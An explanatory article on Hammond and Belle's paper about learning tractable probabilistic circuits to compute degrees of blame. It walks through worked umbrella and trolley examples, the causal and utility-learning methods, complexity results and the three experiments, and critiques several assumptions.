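# Hammond and Belle on learning probabilistic models of moral responsibility and blame

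## The paper and the definition of blame it uses

*Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2021) is a computer science paper by Lewis Hammond and Vaishak Belle. They present a program that learns a probabilistic model from records of decisions and their outcomes, then uses it to compute how blameworthy an action is for an outcome, as a number from 0 to 1. They tried the program on lung cancer diagnosis, team management, and variants of the trolley problem.

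Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have long studied blame, and a few researchers have defined parts of it mathematically. These researchers usually start from causation, holding that an agent can deserve blame only for something its action made a difference to. They illustrated their definitions with small examples that an expert had built by hand. Hammond and Belle doubted that this approach would work for a self-driving car or a kidney exchange, where there are many variables and sometimes very little time. They asked how a program can learn models of moral situations, and of blame, from data, and how it can compute judgments fast enough for a system that has a split second to decide.

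Hammond and Belle take their definition of blame from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and they say several times that they offer no new one. They added the learning, the computation (using probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, a type of probability model) and the experiments. They suspect that other definitions from the literature would fit into the same framework, but did not try any.

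Hammond did the work at the University of Edinburgh before moving to Oxford. Hammond's Oxford profile lists a master's degree in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh and a post as research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Belle directs an artificial intelligence research lab at Edinburgh, according to a university staff page. They posted the first version, *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, as a preprint in October 2018. A shorter paper, *Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, followed at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, and the full article appeared in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in January 2021. All three versions contain the two questions and the borrowed definition. By 2019 Hammond and Belle had added formal propositions relating their scores to the original definition. The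 journal version added a worked example about an umbrella and let earlier decisions and outcomes influence later decisions.

### Causal models and interventions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce their definition with the standard trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get out of its way. Someone at a switchboard can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it would kill one man instead.

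A causal model of this case needs three variables. *A* is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. *O*₁ is 1 if the five die, and *O*₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies. Two equations connect them:

*O*₁ = 1 − *A*

*O*₂ = *A*

Factors outside the model determine *A* itself, and a particular set of values for those factors is called a context. A model together with a context is called a causal setting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow only models without causal loops, so one can solve the equations in order, and every causal setting has exactly one solution. Hammond and Belle divide the variables into context variables for the circumstances, decision variables for what the agent does, and outcome variables for what results.

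An intervention, written do(*a*), models what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It sets *A* to *a*, removes whatever normally determines *A*, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The result can differ from what one would infer by observing that the agent chose *a*. For example, seeing a commuter with an umbrella is evidence that rain is coming, but handing a commuter an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Blame depends on what the action brings about, so the definition uses interventions throughout.

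### How much difference the action made

Agents are rarely sure how the world works or which context they are in. The definition therefore starts from what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call an epistemic state, which has three parts:

1. a set of causal settings that the agent considers possible;
2. a probability for each of them, as things stood before the action;
3. a utility function, which gives each complete way things could turn out a number for how good it is.

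Take an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and an outcome φ. The probability of φ under do(*a*) is the total probability of the causal settings in which φ comes about once *a* is set by hand. The first ingredient of blame is how much likelier *a* makes the outcome than *a′* does:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ | do(*a*)) − Pr(φ | do(*a′*)))

If *a* makes the outcome less likely, δ is 0. In the plain trolley problem, pulling the lever raises the probability of the man's death from 0 to 1, so δ is 1.

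Each value of δ applies to a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a lever and six people. If the agent leaves the lever alone, all six die. If the agent pulls it, five of them still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. For leaving the lever alone, δ is 0 with respect to the five deaths and 0.8 with respect to the sixth. Pulling the lever would have lowered only the sixth person's risk of death, so the agent is to blame only for that death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding which outcomes a defendant is to blame for.

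The definition can use probabilities other than the agent's own. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions may sincerely believe that a drug is safe. In the doctor's case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the doctor should have had after reading the literature, and in general they let the user choose whichever distribution seems most appropriate. A follow-up, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), also notes that the definition takes an epistemic state as input, no matter whose it is. This flexibility leaves a large part of the moral judgment outside the formula, since somebody has to decide what the doctor ought to have known.

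### Why cost matters

On its own, δ gives the wrong answer in some easy cases. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom, but only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and impossible if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, the largest value it can take, even though people do not usually blame Bob.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost. Write *c*(*a*) for the cost of *a*. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* for φ, relative to *a′*, is

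db_N(*a*, *a′*, φ) = δ · (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

The fraction reduces blame when the alternative costs more than the action taken, and the costlier the alternative, the greater the reduction. Otherwise, the fraction is 1 and blame equals δ. The user chooses *N*, which sets how much cost matters. *N* must exceed the cost of every available action, or blame could be negative. A large *N* makes the reduction negligible.

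Suppose that in Bob's case doing nothing has a cost of 0 and dying has a cost of 10. With *N* = 11, Bob's blame is 1 × (11 − 10)/11, or about 0.09. With *N* = 100, it is 0.9. Both values are legitimate under the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount "somewhat subjective" and say that *N* should vary with the situation, so a score of 0.4 means little unless the reader knows which *N* was used.

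The last step removes the dependence on one particular alternative by defining the overall degree of blameworthiness, db_N(*a*, φ), as the maximum of db_N(*a*, *a′*, φ) over all the alternatives *a′*. The agent's action is therefore compared with whichever alternative makes it look worst. If Bob could also have saved Tom by throwing him a rope, with almost no effort or risk, the deadly option no longer excuses him.

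The formula doesn't require φ to be bad, so the user has to judge whether an outcome is a harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that if Bob could have shot Tom at no cost but does nothing, and Tom lives, Bob gets a blameworthiness of 1 for Tom's being alive. They treat praise separately for this reason.

### The umbrella example

Hammond and Belle use a small case to work out how blameworthy a man named Alfred is for being late to work if he goes back for his umbrella. Alfred is on his way to work and thinks there is an even chance of rain. If he goes back, there is an even chance that he will be late. Being on time is worth 2 to him and staying dry is worth 3, so arriving on time and dry is worth 5.

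It either rains or does not, and going back either makes Alfred late or does not, which gives four causal settings, each with probability 0.25. As a baseline for measuring cost, Hammond and Belle assume that in each setting Alfred would by default fetch the umbrella if and only if it is going to rain, although he does not know whether it will.

| Causal setting | Utility by default | Utility if he fetches the umbrella | Utility if he leaves it |
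|---|---|---|---|
| No rain, going back makes him late | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Rain, going back makes him late | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| No rain, going back causes no delay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rain, going back causes no delay | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Alfred is late in two of the four settings if he goes back, a probability of 0.5, and in none if he does not, so δ = 0.5.

The cost of an action is the average utility that it loses against the default. Fetching the umbrella costs 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, and leaving it costs 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. The alternative is therefore costlier by 0.5. With *N* = 2,

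db₂ = 0.5 × (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.375

Alfred had only one alternative, so this is also his overall blame. The discount reduces the 0.5 he would have got from δ alone by a quarter, because going back was the better choice on average. If Alfred instead leaves the umbrella and arrives wet, δ is again 0.5, but he gets no discount because the alternative was better on average, so his blame stays at 0.5.

### Two notions of cost

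Alfred's calculation already departs from the original definition, in a way that is easy to miss because the formula for blame is the same.

For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, cost means what it takes to perform the action. They compute it from a chosen set of "action-cost variables", which describe whether the action is difficult, dangerous or emotionally hard. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* explains cost in the same way, giving effort, time, emotional cost and bad consequences such as death as examples. The modeller has some freedom in choosing these variables, but the full version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper (2018), where cost is an expected loss of utility, sets limits. The effect of an action on these variables may never leave the agent better off than the default, and leaving out one of the variables may never increase the action's calculated cost.

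Hammond and Belle drop these limits and count every outcome variable. In their system the cost of an action is simply its expected utility with the sign reversed:

*c*(*a*) = −(expected utility of the outcomes under do(*a*))

For Alfred this gives −4 for fetching the umbrella and −3.5 for leaving it. The difference is still 0.5, and the blame formula uses only the difference, so the score does not change. Hammond and Belle prove that the two calculations always agree, and conclude that their blame scores match the original ones. This conclusion holds if one measures the original cost over all outcomes, as their restatement does, but not if one picks out action-cost variables, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intended.

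In the umbrella example, this triples Alfred's blame. Lateness is the harm he is being blamed for, and it also counts towards the costs of both fetching the umbrella and leaving it. The original limits would exclude it from both. In the setting where it rains and going back makes him late, leaving the umbrella would get him to work on time, which is a gain over the default, so only getting wet would count as a cost. Fetching the umbrella would then cost 0, leaving it would cost 1.5, and Alfred's blame would be 0.5 × (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.125. Counting lateness makes fetching the umbrella more costly, which narrows the gap between the two costs and gives him less of an excuse.

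In the trolley problem the change works in the agent's favour. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that someone who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death, and they use a separate definition of intention to capture the fact that the agent meant to save five people. If utility is the number of survivors and all of it counts as cost, doing nothing costs 4 more than pulling the lever, because it leaves one person alive instead of five. With *N* = 6, blame for the man's death drops from 1 to 1 × (6 − 4)/6, or one third. Many people will find that closer to their own view, since most think it reasonable to pull the lever. But the excuse is now that the action did more good than harm overall, which is a different kind of excuse from Bob's. In a footnote to the 2018 preprint, Hammond and Belle acknowledged that their quantitative framework implicitly takes a consequentialist stance,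 which judges actions by their results.

Hammond and Belle also change the condition on *N*, requiring it to exceed the highest expected utility of any action. This differs from the original condition in Alfred's case, though they call the two trivially equivalent. The original requires *N* to be above 1 and theirs requires it to be above 4, so the *N* = 2 in their own example would fail their condition. With *N* above 4, Alfred's blame could not fall below 0.4375, however much weight the user wanted to give to cost.

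Bob fares worst. Suppose the utility function values his life and Tom's equally, at 10 each. Whether Bob does nothing or sacrifices himself, one man lives and one dies, so the two actions have the same expected utility and his blame is not discounted. With *N* = 11 his blame is 1, compared with about 0.09 under the original definition. His blame is discounted only if the utility function values his life above Tom's, as Bob's own might.

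## How blame is computed from a learned model

The examples so far took the probabilities and utilities as given. Hammond and Belle's program learns them from records of decisions. It uses these records, and any logical constraints the user adds, to build a PSDD (probabilistic sentential decision diagram), which stores the probability of every combination of circumstances, decisions and outcomes. It then learns a utility function, unless the user supplies one. The user names an action, an outcome and a value of *N*, and the program applies the blame formula.

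### A small circuit

Hammond and Belle illustrate the PSDD with Alfred's umbrella. It has four yes/no variables: rain (*R*), fetching the umbrella (*U*), being late (*L*) and arriving wet (*W*). It rains on half of all days, and in the imagined records people fetch the umbrella on 66.7% of rainy days and 44.4% of dry ones. Two constraints describe how the situation works:

*W* ↔ (*R* ∧ ¬*U*): a person arrives wet exactly when it rains and they have no umbrella.

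¬*U* → ¬*L*: a person who does not go back is not late.

Four yes/no variables have 16 combinations, and these constraints leave six. The learned PSDD sorts the six into three branches.

| Branch | Probability | Within the branch |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, no umbrella | 0.278 | On time and dry |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.167 | On time and wet |
| Umbrella | 0.556 | Dry; rain has probability 0.6, lateness 0.5 |

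The probability of a complete case is the product of the numbers along the only path that fits it. For a rainy day on which Alfred fetches the umbrella and arrives late but dry, this is 0.556 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.167. A case that breaks a constraint fits no path and has probability zero. For a partial description, the program adds the probabilities of all matching paths. Lateness occurs only in the umbrella branch, so its probability is 0.556 × 0.5 = 0.278.

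Larger PSDDs repeat this pattern at every level. A decision node divides its variables into two groups, *x* and *y*, and lists conditions *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ on the first group, exactly one of which holds in any case. Each condition *p*ᵢ has a weight θᵢ and a sub-circuit *s*ᵢ for the second group. If *x* satisfies condition *p*ⱼ, then

Pr(*x*, *y*) = θⱼ · Pr(*x* under *p*ⱼ) · Pr(*y* under *s*ⱼ)

In the umbrella circuit, the first group consists of rain and umbrella, and the second of lateness and wetness. A binary tree called a vtree determines how the variables divide at each level.

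Hammond and Belle build their circuits with two existing tools. The SDD Package turns the constraints into a circuit without probabilities by combining small formulas into larger ones. LearnPSDD then adds the weights that make the records most probable. Since exactly one branch applies to each record, these weights are simple fractions, such as 0.556, the fraction of records in which the person fetched the umbrella. LearnPSDD can also smooth the weights, so that a combination the constraints allow keeps a small probability even if it never occurs in the records. When there are no constraints, LearnPSDD learns the vtree from the data by separating variables that carry little information about each other. It then enlarges the circuit until the fit stops improving or it reaches a limit on time or size.

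### From many causal models to one distribution

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition needs a probability for each causal setting, whereas a PSDD only has probabilities for combinations of values. Since each causal setting has exactly one solution, Hammond and Belle can take the probability of a combination to be the total probability of the causal settings that produce it:

Pr(*X*, *Y*) = Σ Pr_HK(*F*, *X*), summed over every *F* that produces *Y* in context *X*

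Here Pr_HK is the original distribution over causal settings, each with equations *F* and context *X*. The translation works only if all the causal models have the same variables, with the same possible values. Hammond and Belle call this their critical assumption and consider it mild, since every record has to cover the same variables anyway.

The sum discards information about causes, because different equations can produce the same combinations. Suppose people fetch an umbrella exactly when it rains. The constraint *U* ↔ *R* captures this, but it would also hold if umbrellas caused rain. The PSDD is the same in both cases, even though setting *R* by hand would change *U* only in the first.

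### Computing an intervention

The direction of causation has to come from outside the circuit, and Hammond and Belle take it from the order of events. They call everything that precedes a decision PRE: the context, earlier decisions and the outcomes of those decisions. They assume that PRE includes every common influence on the decision and on what follows it. Under this assumption, back-door adjustment gives the effect of the action from observed probabilities alone:

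Pr(φ | do(*a*)) = Σ Pr(φ | *a*, PRE) · Pr(PRE), summed over all values of PRE

Back-door adjustment takes the probability of the outcome among people who took the action in each set of circumstances, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common the circumstances are overall. In the umbrella circuit, people who leave the umbrella arrive wet with probability 0.375, which is low because people tend to leave it on dry days. The adjustment gives rainy and dry days their overall weight of one half each, so the probability of arriving wet under do(¬*U*) is 0.5. This matches Alfred's δ of 0.5 under the original definition for leaving the umbrella and getting wet.

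Hammond and Belle use the formula only for interventions on decisions, the only kind the blame definition requires. The formula can fail for interventions on other variables. If Alfred cycles to work and wet clothes slow him down, his umbrella choice affects both how wet he is and how late he is, so adjusting for rain alone would misestimate the effect of wetness on lateness.

The formula can also fail for decisions if the records leave something out. In Hammond and Belle's example, Alfred can see from his window whether the bus is coming, which affects both whether he goes back for the umbrella and whether he is late. Suppose he fetches the umbrella only when no bus is in sight, and that on those days he would be late anyway. If nobody records the bus, then in the data he is late whenever he fetches the umbrella and on time whenever he does not. The formula then gives a δ of 1 for an action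 that made no difference, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

The formula also requires every action to have a nonzero probability in every circumstance, because otherwise the program would divide by zero. In Hammond and Belle's worked example, Alfred's causal settings assume that he fetches the umbrella if and only if it rains, so the translated distribution violates this requirement by giving probability zero to fetching it on a dry day. The equations in the original definition still determine what would happen if he fetched it on a dry day, but the translated definition lacks them. Hammond and Belle's proof that the two definitions give equal blame scores therefore needs this extra condition. The umbrella PSDD meets it only because the imagined people in its records sometimes fetch umbrellas on dry days.

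### Where the causal information comes from

In *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ioannis Papantonis and Belle gave a method for deriving a causal graph from a PSDD alone. In this graph, every dependence between the original variables comes from a hidden common cause, so setting one variable by hand never changes the others, and a blame score computed from the graph would always be 0. Papantonis and Belle called the usefulness of these models for causal reasoning "questionable", though they noted that someone who already has the causal graph can reason from that. Hammond and Belle's method avoids the problem because the user specifies which variables are contexts, decisions and outcomes.

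Several later methods also take the causal structure as an input. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (2022) describes how to compile a known causal graph into a circuit. To compute an intervention, one sets the parameters of the chosen variable to 1 and evaluates the circuit. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, use such circuits to let experts correct a classifier's intermediate predictions and to update whatever depends on them. They must still assume no unrecorded common causes, so their system would also go wrong in the bus example.

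*Interventional Sum-Product Networks* (2021) describes a different approach, in which a neural network learns to set a circuit's parameters for each intervention. *χSPN* (2024) is a model of the same family for domains that mix discrete and continuous variables. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, object that the 2021 method does not guarantee exact answers and needs fully observed data.

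### Learning utilities from choices

The cost of an action depends on a utility function, which the program can learn from the choices in the records. Hammond and Belle assume that the probability of a decision *D* in context *X* is proportional to some function *f* of its expected utility:

Pr(*D* | *X*) ∝ *f*(Σ U(*O*) · Pr(*O* | *D*, *X*)), summed over outcomes *O*

Their program uses the simplest *f*, which leaves the expected utility unchanged, so an option that people choose twice as often is given twice the expected utility. In the linear version, each outcome variable has a weight, and the utility of a result is the sum of the weights of the outcomes that occurred. The program sets up an equation for each decision in each context and looks for the non-negative weights that minimise the total squared error plus a penalty for large weights (regularisation). The user can also let the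 weights depend on the context.

Hammond and Belle call the assumption "relatively uncontroversial" and restate it as the principle that people more often choose options with higher expected utility, but that principle is much weaker than strict proportionality. Proportionality implies that an option nobody takes is worth nothing, so a person who reliably picks the slightly better of two good options seems to place no value on the other. Pooling people's choices causes another problem. If 60% of people would always divert a trolley and 40% never would, the program fits the same utilities as it would for one person who can hardly decide.

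These details matter because the blame formula depends on how much two expected utilities differ, so two functions that rank all options alike can still give different scores. Hammond and Belle allow other choices of *f*, including one close to a standard economic model in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its expected utility. They also acknowledge that people's choices may not reflect what they want, as with a smoker who is trying to quit, and that records of human decisions may contain unethical biases.

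The umbrella records fit the assumption exactly. With utilities of 3 for staying dry and 2 for being on time, fetching the umbrella on a rainy day is worth 4 on average and leaving it is worth 2, so people should fetch it with probability 4/6, or 0.667. On a dry day, fetching it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 5, so the probability is 4/9, or 0.444. But Hammond and Belle's regression would not recover the original utilities from these records. Choice probabilities add up to 1 in every context, so the fit pushes the total utility of the options towards the same value on rainy and dry days, although the true totals are 6 and 9. With one set of weights for both kinds of day and no regularisation, staying dry comes out worth 1.28 times as much as being on time, instead of 1.5 times. Allowing a separate constant of proportionality for each context would fix this.

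### How tractable a blame score is

Hammond and Belle chose PSDDs because a single probability query takes time linear in the size of the circuit. This is an advantage because, as Leland and Choi (2025) note in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, finding the probability of a partial description is in general #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Other kinds of query may still be slow, however. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) explains that different structural properties of a circuit make different queries tractable.

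A blame score takes many queries. The program goes through the possible combinations of contexts, decisions and outcomes and evaluates the circuit for each. With *n* yes/no variables in total, computing δ takes time of order

2ⁿ · (|φ| + |*P*|)

where |φ| is the length of the formula that describes the outcome and |*P*| is the size of the circuit. The overall score repeats this for every available action. Hammond and Belle state the exponential bound openly, and answer that the program can skip any combination the constraints rule out. In their experiments this removes almost everything:

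| Experiment | Yes/no variables | All combinations | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 12 | 4,096 | 52 |
| Teamwork | 21 | 2,097,152 | 4,800 |
| Trolley problems | 23 | 8,388,608 | 180 |

Much of this reduction only removes combinations that exist because of how the program stores its data. The program stores a variable with six possible values as six yes/no variables, and the constraints require exactly one of them to be true. The teamwork data have six game levels, 32 strategies and two ratings on a five-point scale, which makes 6 × 32 × 5 × 5 = 4,800 combinations. The constraints there exclude nothing that could have happened in the game. In the trolley problems, the constraints also determine who survives each action, but the number of combinations left is small mainly because there are only 30 contexts and four actions. Each new yes/no variable that the constraints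 leave free would double that number.

Later research suggests that a better algorithm could avoid much of this computation. Wang and Kwiatkowska proved that back-door adjustment is #P-hard even on circuits with two structural properties that every PSDD has. They also showed that it takes only polynomial time if the circuit meets a further condition, which is roughly that the action and the variables in PRE are enough to determine which branch applies. A PSDD can meet this condition if its vtree separates those variables from the rest at the top. The umbrella circuit meets it because its first step sorts cases by rain and umbrella. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) reduced the time from quadratic to linear in the circuit's size for circuits where PRE alone also determines the branch. The umbrella circuit does not meet this stricter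 condition, because its umbrella branch contains both rainy and dry days.

Wang and Kwiatkowska tested their method on data from five standard probability models. Computing time grew roughly in line with the number of variables to adjust for, which reached 202. With four variables to adjust for, simply counting cases was much more accurate than the circuit, with an error of 0.014 against 0.269 on one dataset. The circuit was more accurate with 202 variables, with an error of 0.038 against 0.098.

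These time bounds do not include the learning step, which is often approximate and has no comparable guarantee. Hammond and Belle leave a full evaluation of tractability in more complex domains to future work, so their experiments do not show that the program is fast enough for a system that must decide in a split second.

### Constraints as moral rules

Hammond and Belle also find PSDDs philosophically attractive. Many people seem to reason with both moral rules, such as a ban on killing, and judgements about which outcome is best. A PSDD combines logical constraints with probabilities learned from choices, so they suggest that the constraints could serve as the rules. For example, a user could require that any human life take priority over a pet's. In the 2019 workshop paper, they argued that such a framework could help bring about "provably moral AI".

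Their experiments do not test the idea, because none of the constraints is a moral rule. Most describe how the situation works. For example, a player is on one level at a time, nobody stands on both tracks, and a test has a result only if a doctor performs it. The closest to a rule of conduct is a treatment protocol in the lung cancer model, which rules out surgery if an examination of the lymph nodes in the chest is positive. But surgery is an outcome in that model, so the model cannot be used to compute blame for the choice to operate.

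A deeper problem also follows from Hammond and Belle's formula, though they do not discuss it. A PSDD gives probability zero to whatever its constraints exclude, so it treats forbidden actions as impossible. Suppose a user forbids diverting a trolley away from a pet and towards a person, and someone does it anyway. The formula uses the probability that the person dies given that action in those circumstances, which the model computes as zero divided by zero. Blame is therefore undefined for whoever broke the rule, and also for anyone who obeyed it, because the overall score compares an action with every alternative, including the forbidden one. Smoothing does not help, since it gives probability only to combinations that the constraints allow.

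Forbidding the result instead of the action works no better. If a constraint rules out a person dying while a pet is saved, then diverting the trolley cannot kill the person in the model, and the blame for that death is 0. A user who wants to enforce such a rule would do better to leave it out of the circuit and define φ as "a person died and a pet was saved". The program could then calculate how blameworthy an action is for breaking the rule.

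## What the three experiments found

Hammond and Belle tried their program on three sets of records: simulated lung cancer patients, players of a management game, and answers to a survey about trolley problems. For each model, they checked whether the probability distribution and utility function were right and whether the blame scores were reasonable.

### The records

The 100,000 lung cancer records are synthetic. Hammond and Belle generated them from a diagram in Nease and Owens (1997), *Use of Influence Diagrams to Structure Medical Decisions*. The diagram shows the decisions involved in lung cancer staging (finding out how far the cancer has spread), and Nease and Owens made it to illustrate general advice on structuring medical decisions.

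A doctor in the diagram first decides whether to order a CT scan, then whether to perform a mediastinoscopy, an operation to examine the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. If the cancer has not reached those nodes, the best treatment is chest surgery. If it has, life expectancy is no higher with surgery than with radiation therapy, which is less risky. Utility is the patient's life expectancy. The simulated doctors follow the recommended strategy with high probability at each step, so they usually check a positive scan with a mediastinoscopy and accept a negative one.

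For the teamwork experiment, Hammond and Belle took 7,446 records from the dataset described in *A dataset of human decision-making in teamwork management* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2017). The data come from a computer game that 1,144 people in Singapore and China played. The player manages ten virtual workers who differ in speed and quality, and assigns them 20 or 30 tasks per round. At the end, the game shows the player's score and whether the player beat an AI opponent. The player then ticks boxes to describe the strategy used and rates six emotions from 0 to 10. In Hammond and Belle's model, the context is the game level, the decision is which of five boxes the player ticked, the outcomes are ratings for quality and timeliness, and utility is the player's reported happiness.

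For the trolley problems, Hammond and Belle ran a small survey of their own. They put one of six characters on the main track and another on the side track: one person, five people, 100 people, the participant's pet, best friend or family. This gives 30 contexts. In each, participants chose one of four actions:

- do nothing, so that whoever is on the main track dies;
- flip a switch, which diverts the trolley to the side track with probability 0.6;
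- push whoever is on the side track in front of the trolley, which stops it with probability 0.8;
- jump in front of the trolley, which saves everyone else for certain.

Participants knew these probabilities in advance. Hammond and Belle made pushing more reliable than the switch because people are usually more reluctant to push someone. The survey produced 360 records, or 12 per context on average.

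### How well the models fit

Hammond and Belle measured fit by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a record. Values closer to zero are better. They compared PSDDs learned with and without logical constraints, and also tested a sum-product network, a more common tractable circuit with no built-in way to enforce such constraints. The table gives each model's log-likelihood on records kept back for testing, with its size in brackets.

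| Experiment | PSDD with constraints | PSDD without constraints | Sum-product network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | −2.063 (134) | −2.564 (436) | −3.158 (1,430) |
| Teamwork | −5.457 (370) | −5.556 (931) | −7.658 (3,550) |
| Trolley problems | −4.785 (368) | −6.529 (511) | −15.765 (3,207) |

Constraints made the models smaller and more accurate in all three experiments. They helped least in the teamwork experiment, where they raised the probability the models assigned to a typical test record by about 10%, and most in the trolley experiment, where they raised it almost sixfold. This makes sense, since ruling out impossible combinations in advance leaves less to learn from the data, and the trolley survey had the fewest records.

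Two simple baselines that Hammond and Belle do not give help interpret the trolley figures. A model that ignored the survey and treated the 180 combinations allowed by the constraints as equally likely would score −5.19. This is better than the unconstrained PSDD and not much worse than the constrained one, so most of the constrained model's advantage came from the rules Hammond and Belle wrote. A model that treated all 8,388,608 combinations as equally likely, including the impossible ones, would score −15.94. The sum-product network did barely better than that, so it had learned almost nothing. Hammond and Belle built it with the example settings from the documentation of Tachyon, an open-source library, and say they did not intend a thorough benchmark. The comparison is good evidence for using constraints, but weak evidence that PSDDs are better than a well-tuned alternative.

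Hammond and Belle also compared the models' decisions with those in the data. The lung cancer model came close to most of the five decision probabilities they had used to generate the records, and it favoured the correct decision at every point. The teamwork model roughly matched how often players used each strategy, with larger errors for rare ones. In the trolley experiment, the model's most likely action matched the survey's most popular action in all 30 contexts. This comparison includes the answers the model learned from, so it tests how well the model summarises the survey but not whether it could predict the choices of new people.

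A good average fit also does not guarantee accurate blame scores. A score can depend on the outcomes of one action in one context, and the data may contain only a few records of that combination.

### Whether the learned utilities are right

Only the teamwork experiment could independently test the assumption that people choose an option in proportion to its expected utility, because it recorded both what real people chose and how happy they were afterwards.

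The test did not support the assumption that people more often choose what gives them higher utility. When Hammond and Belle plotted how often players used each strategy against the average happiness of those who used it, they found no obvious positive relationship. They suggest three explanations: players may not have played enough to learn which strategies work, they may have misreported their strategies, or the strategies may have had little effect on the result. They still call the assumption eminently plausible and conclude that the data are not enough to refute it.

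Details of the dataset make these explanations credible. Yu and colleagues report that players finished an average of 10.9 games in Singapore and 4.9 in China, which is too few to compare 32 combinations of strategies over six levels well. Players also described their strategies only after seeing their scores. But if the data are too poor to count against the assumption, they are also too poor to support it. The other two experiments do not support it either, because the simulated doctors mostly maximised expected utility as Hammond and Belle had programmed them to, and the trolley survey did not measure utility.

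The utilities learned from the players' choices were also slightly wrong. A higher rating should have a higher utility, and this held for timeliness, but the top rating for quality had only the third-highest utility. Hammond and Belle noticed that the learned weights were almost identical to how often each rating occurred, and took this as further evidence that strategies hardly affected results. The match follows from how the program fits utilities. If every strategy leads to the same mix of outcomes, choices provide no information about which outcomes people prefer, and the regression, which penalises large weights, gives each outcome a weight proportional to its frequency.

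In the trolley experiment, however, Hammond and Belle treated a similar match as a success. They had no measure of how much participants valued each character, so they compared the learned weights with how often each character survived in the records. The two were close, and they concluded that the program had captured the correct utility function "to a high degree of accuracy". The program learned its weights from a distribution that already includes these survival rates, which favours a match. Hammond and Belle partly concede this problem, but still consider the check justified and think it fits how most participants answered.

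Survival rates are also a poor measure of value because they can result from a rule against interfering. Suppose a participant thinks it wrong to interfere and always does nothing. Every character then survives when on the side track and dies when on the main track, for a survival rate of one half, while the participant always survives. These rates give no information about how much the participant values anyone, but treating them as values would imply that the participant cares equally about a pet and 100 people, and twice as much about their own life.

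The lung cancer utilities did better, though on an easier test, because Hammond and Belle expected to recover only the order of the life expectancies, not their values. The program gave the highest utility, 1.000, to successful surgery on a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and an average of 0.134 to outcomes in which the patient died.

### The blame scores

Hammond and Belle write that it may be impossible to measure how correct a blame score is without an extensive survey of human opinions. They instead required the score to be zero where no blame is due and higher where they would expect more blame. They report that their queries succeeded in a variety of settings and give these examples. The cost importance *N* is 1 except in the two cases with five people on the main track, where it is 0.762.

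| Action | Outcome | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Not performing a mediastinoscopy | Patient dies during diagnosis | 0 |
| Relying on a CT scan alone | Wrong treatment | 0.013 |
| Relying on a mediastinoscopy alone | Wrong treatment | 0.000 |
| Giving more tasks to better workers (level 1) | Low quality rating | 0 |
| Not spreading tasks uniformly | No top rating for timeliness | 0.002 |
| Not allocating tasks at random | No top rating for timeliness | 0 |
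| Flipping the switch, compared with doing nothing | Five people on the main track die | 0 |
| Flipping the switch, compared with every alternative | Five people on the main track die | 0.307 |
| Flipping the switch, family on the side track with probability 0.3 | Family dies | 0.264 |
| The same, with probability 0.6 | Family dies | 0.554 |
| Doing nothing, family on the side track with probability 0.3 | 100 people on the main track die | 0.153 |
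| The same, with probability 0.6 | 100 people on the main track die | 0.110 |

All of these results fit Hammond and Belle's expectations, but the models' constraints almost guaranteed some of them. In the lung cancer model, a patient can die during diagnosis only if the doctor performs a mediastinoscopy, so skipping it would get a score of zero whatever the records contained. In the trolley model, the five people on the main track are certain to die if the agent does nothing, so flipping the switch cannot make their deaths more likely. These zeros confirm that the program applies the formula correctly, but they don't test what it learned.

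The comparison between the two medical tests depends more on the data. It concerns patients whose cancer has not spread to the lymph nodes and who should therefore have surgery. A CT scan gives more false positives than a mediastinoscopy, so a doctor who relies on the scan is more likely to withhold surgery by mistake. The scan received the higher score, as Hammond and Belle expected.

Hammond and Belle list test results among the context variables, but their constraints allow a result only if the doctor performs the test. Back-door adjustment for the effect of skipping a scan therefore needs the probability of an outcome for patients with a positive scan result but no scan. That probability is undefined, and Hammond and Belle do not explain how the program handled these cases, so it is hard to know what the 0.013 measures.

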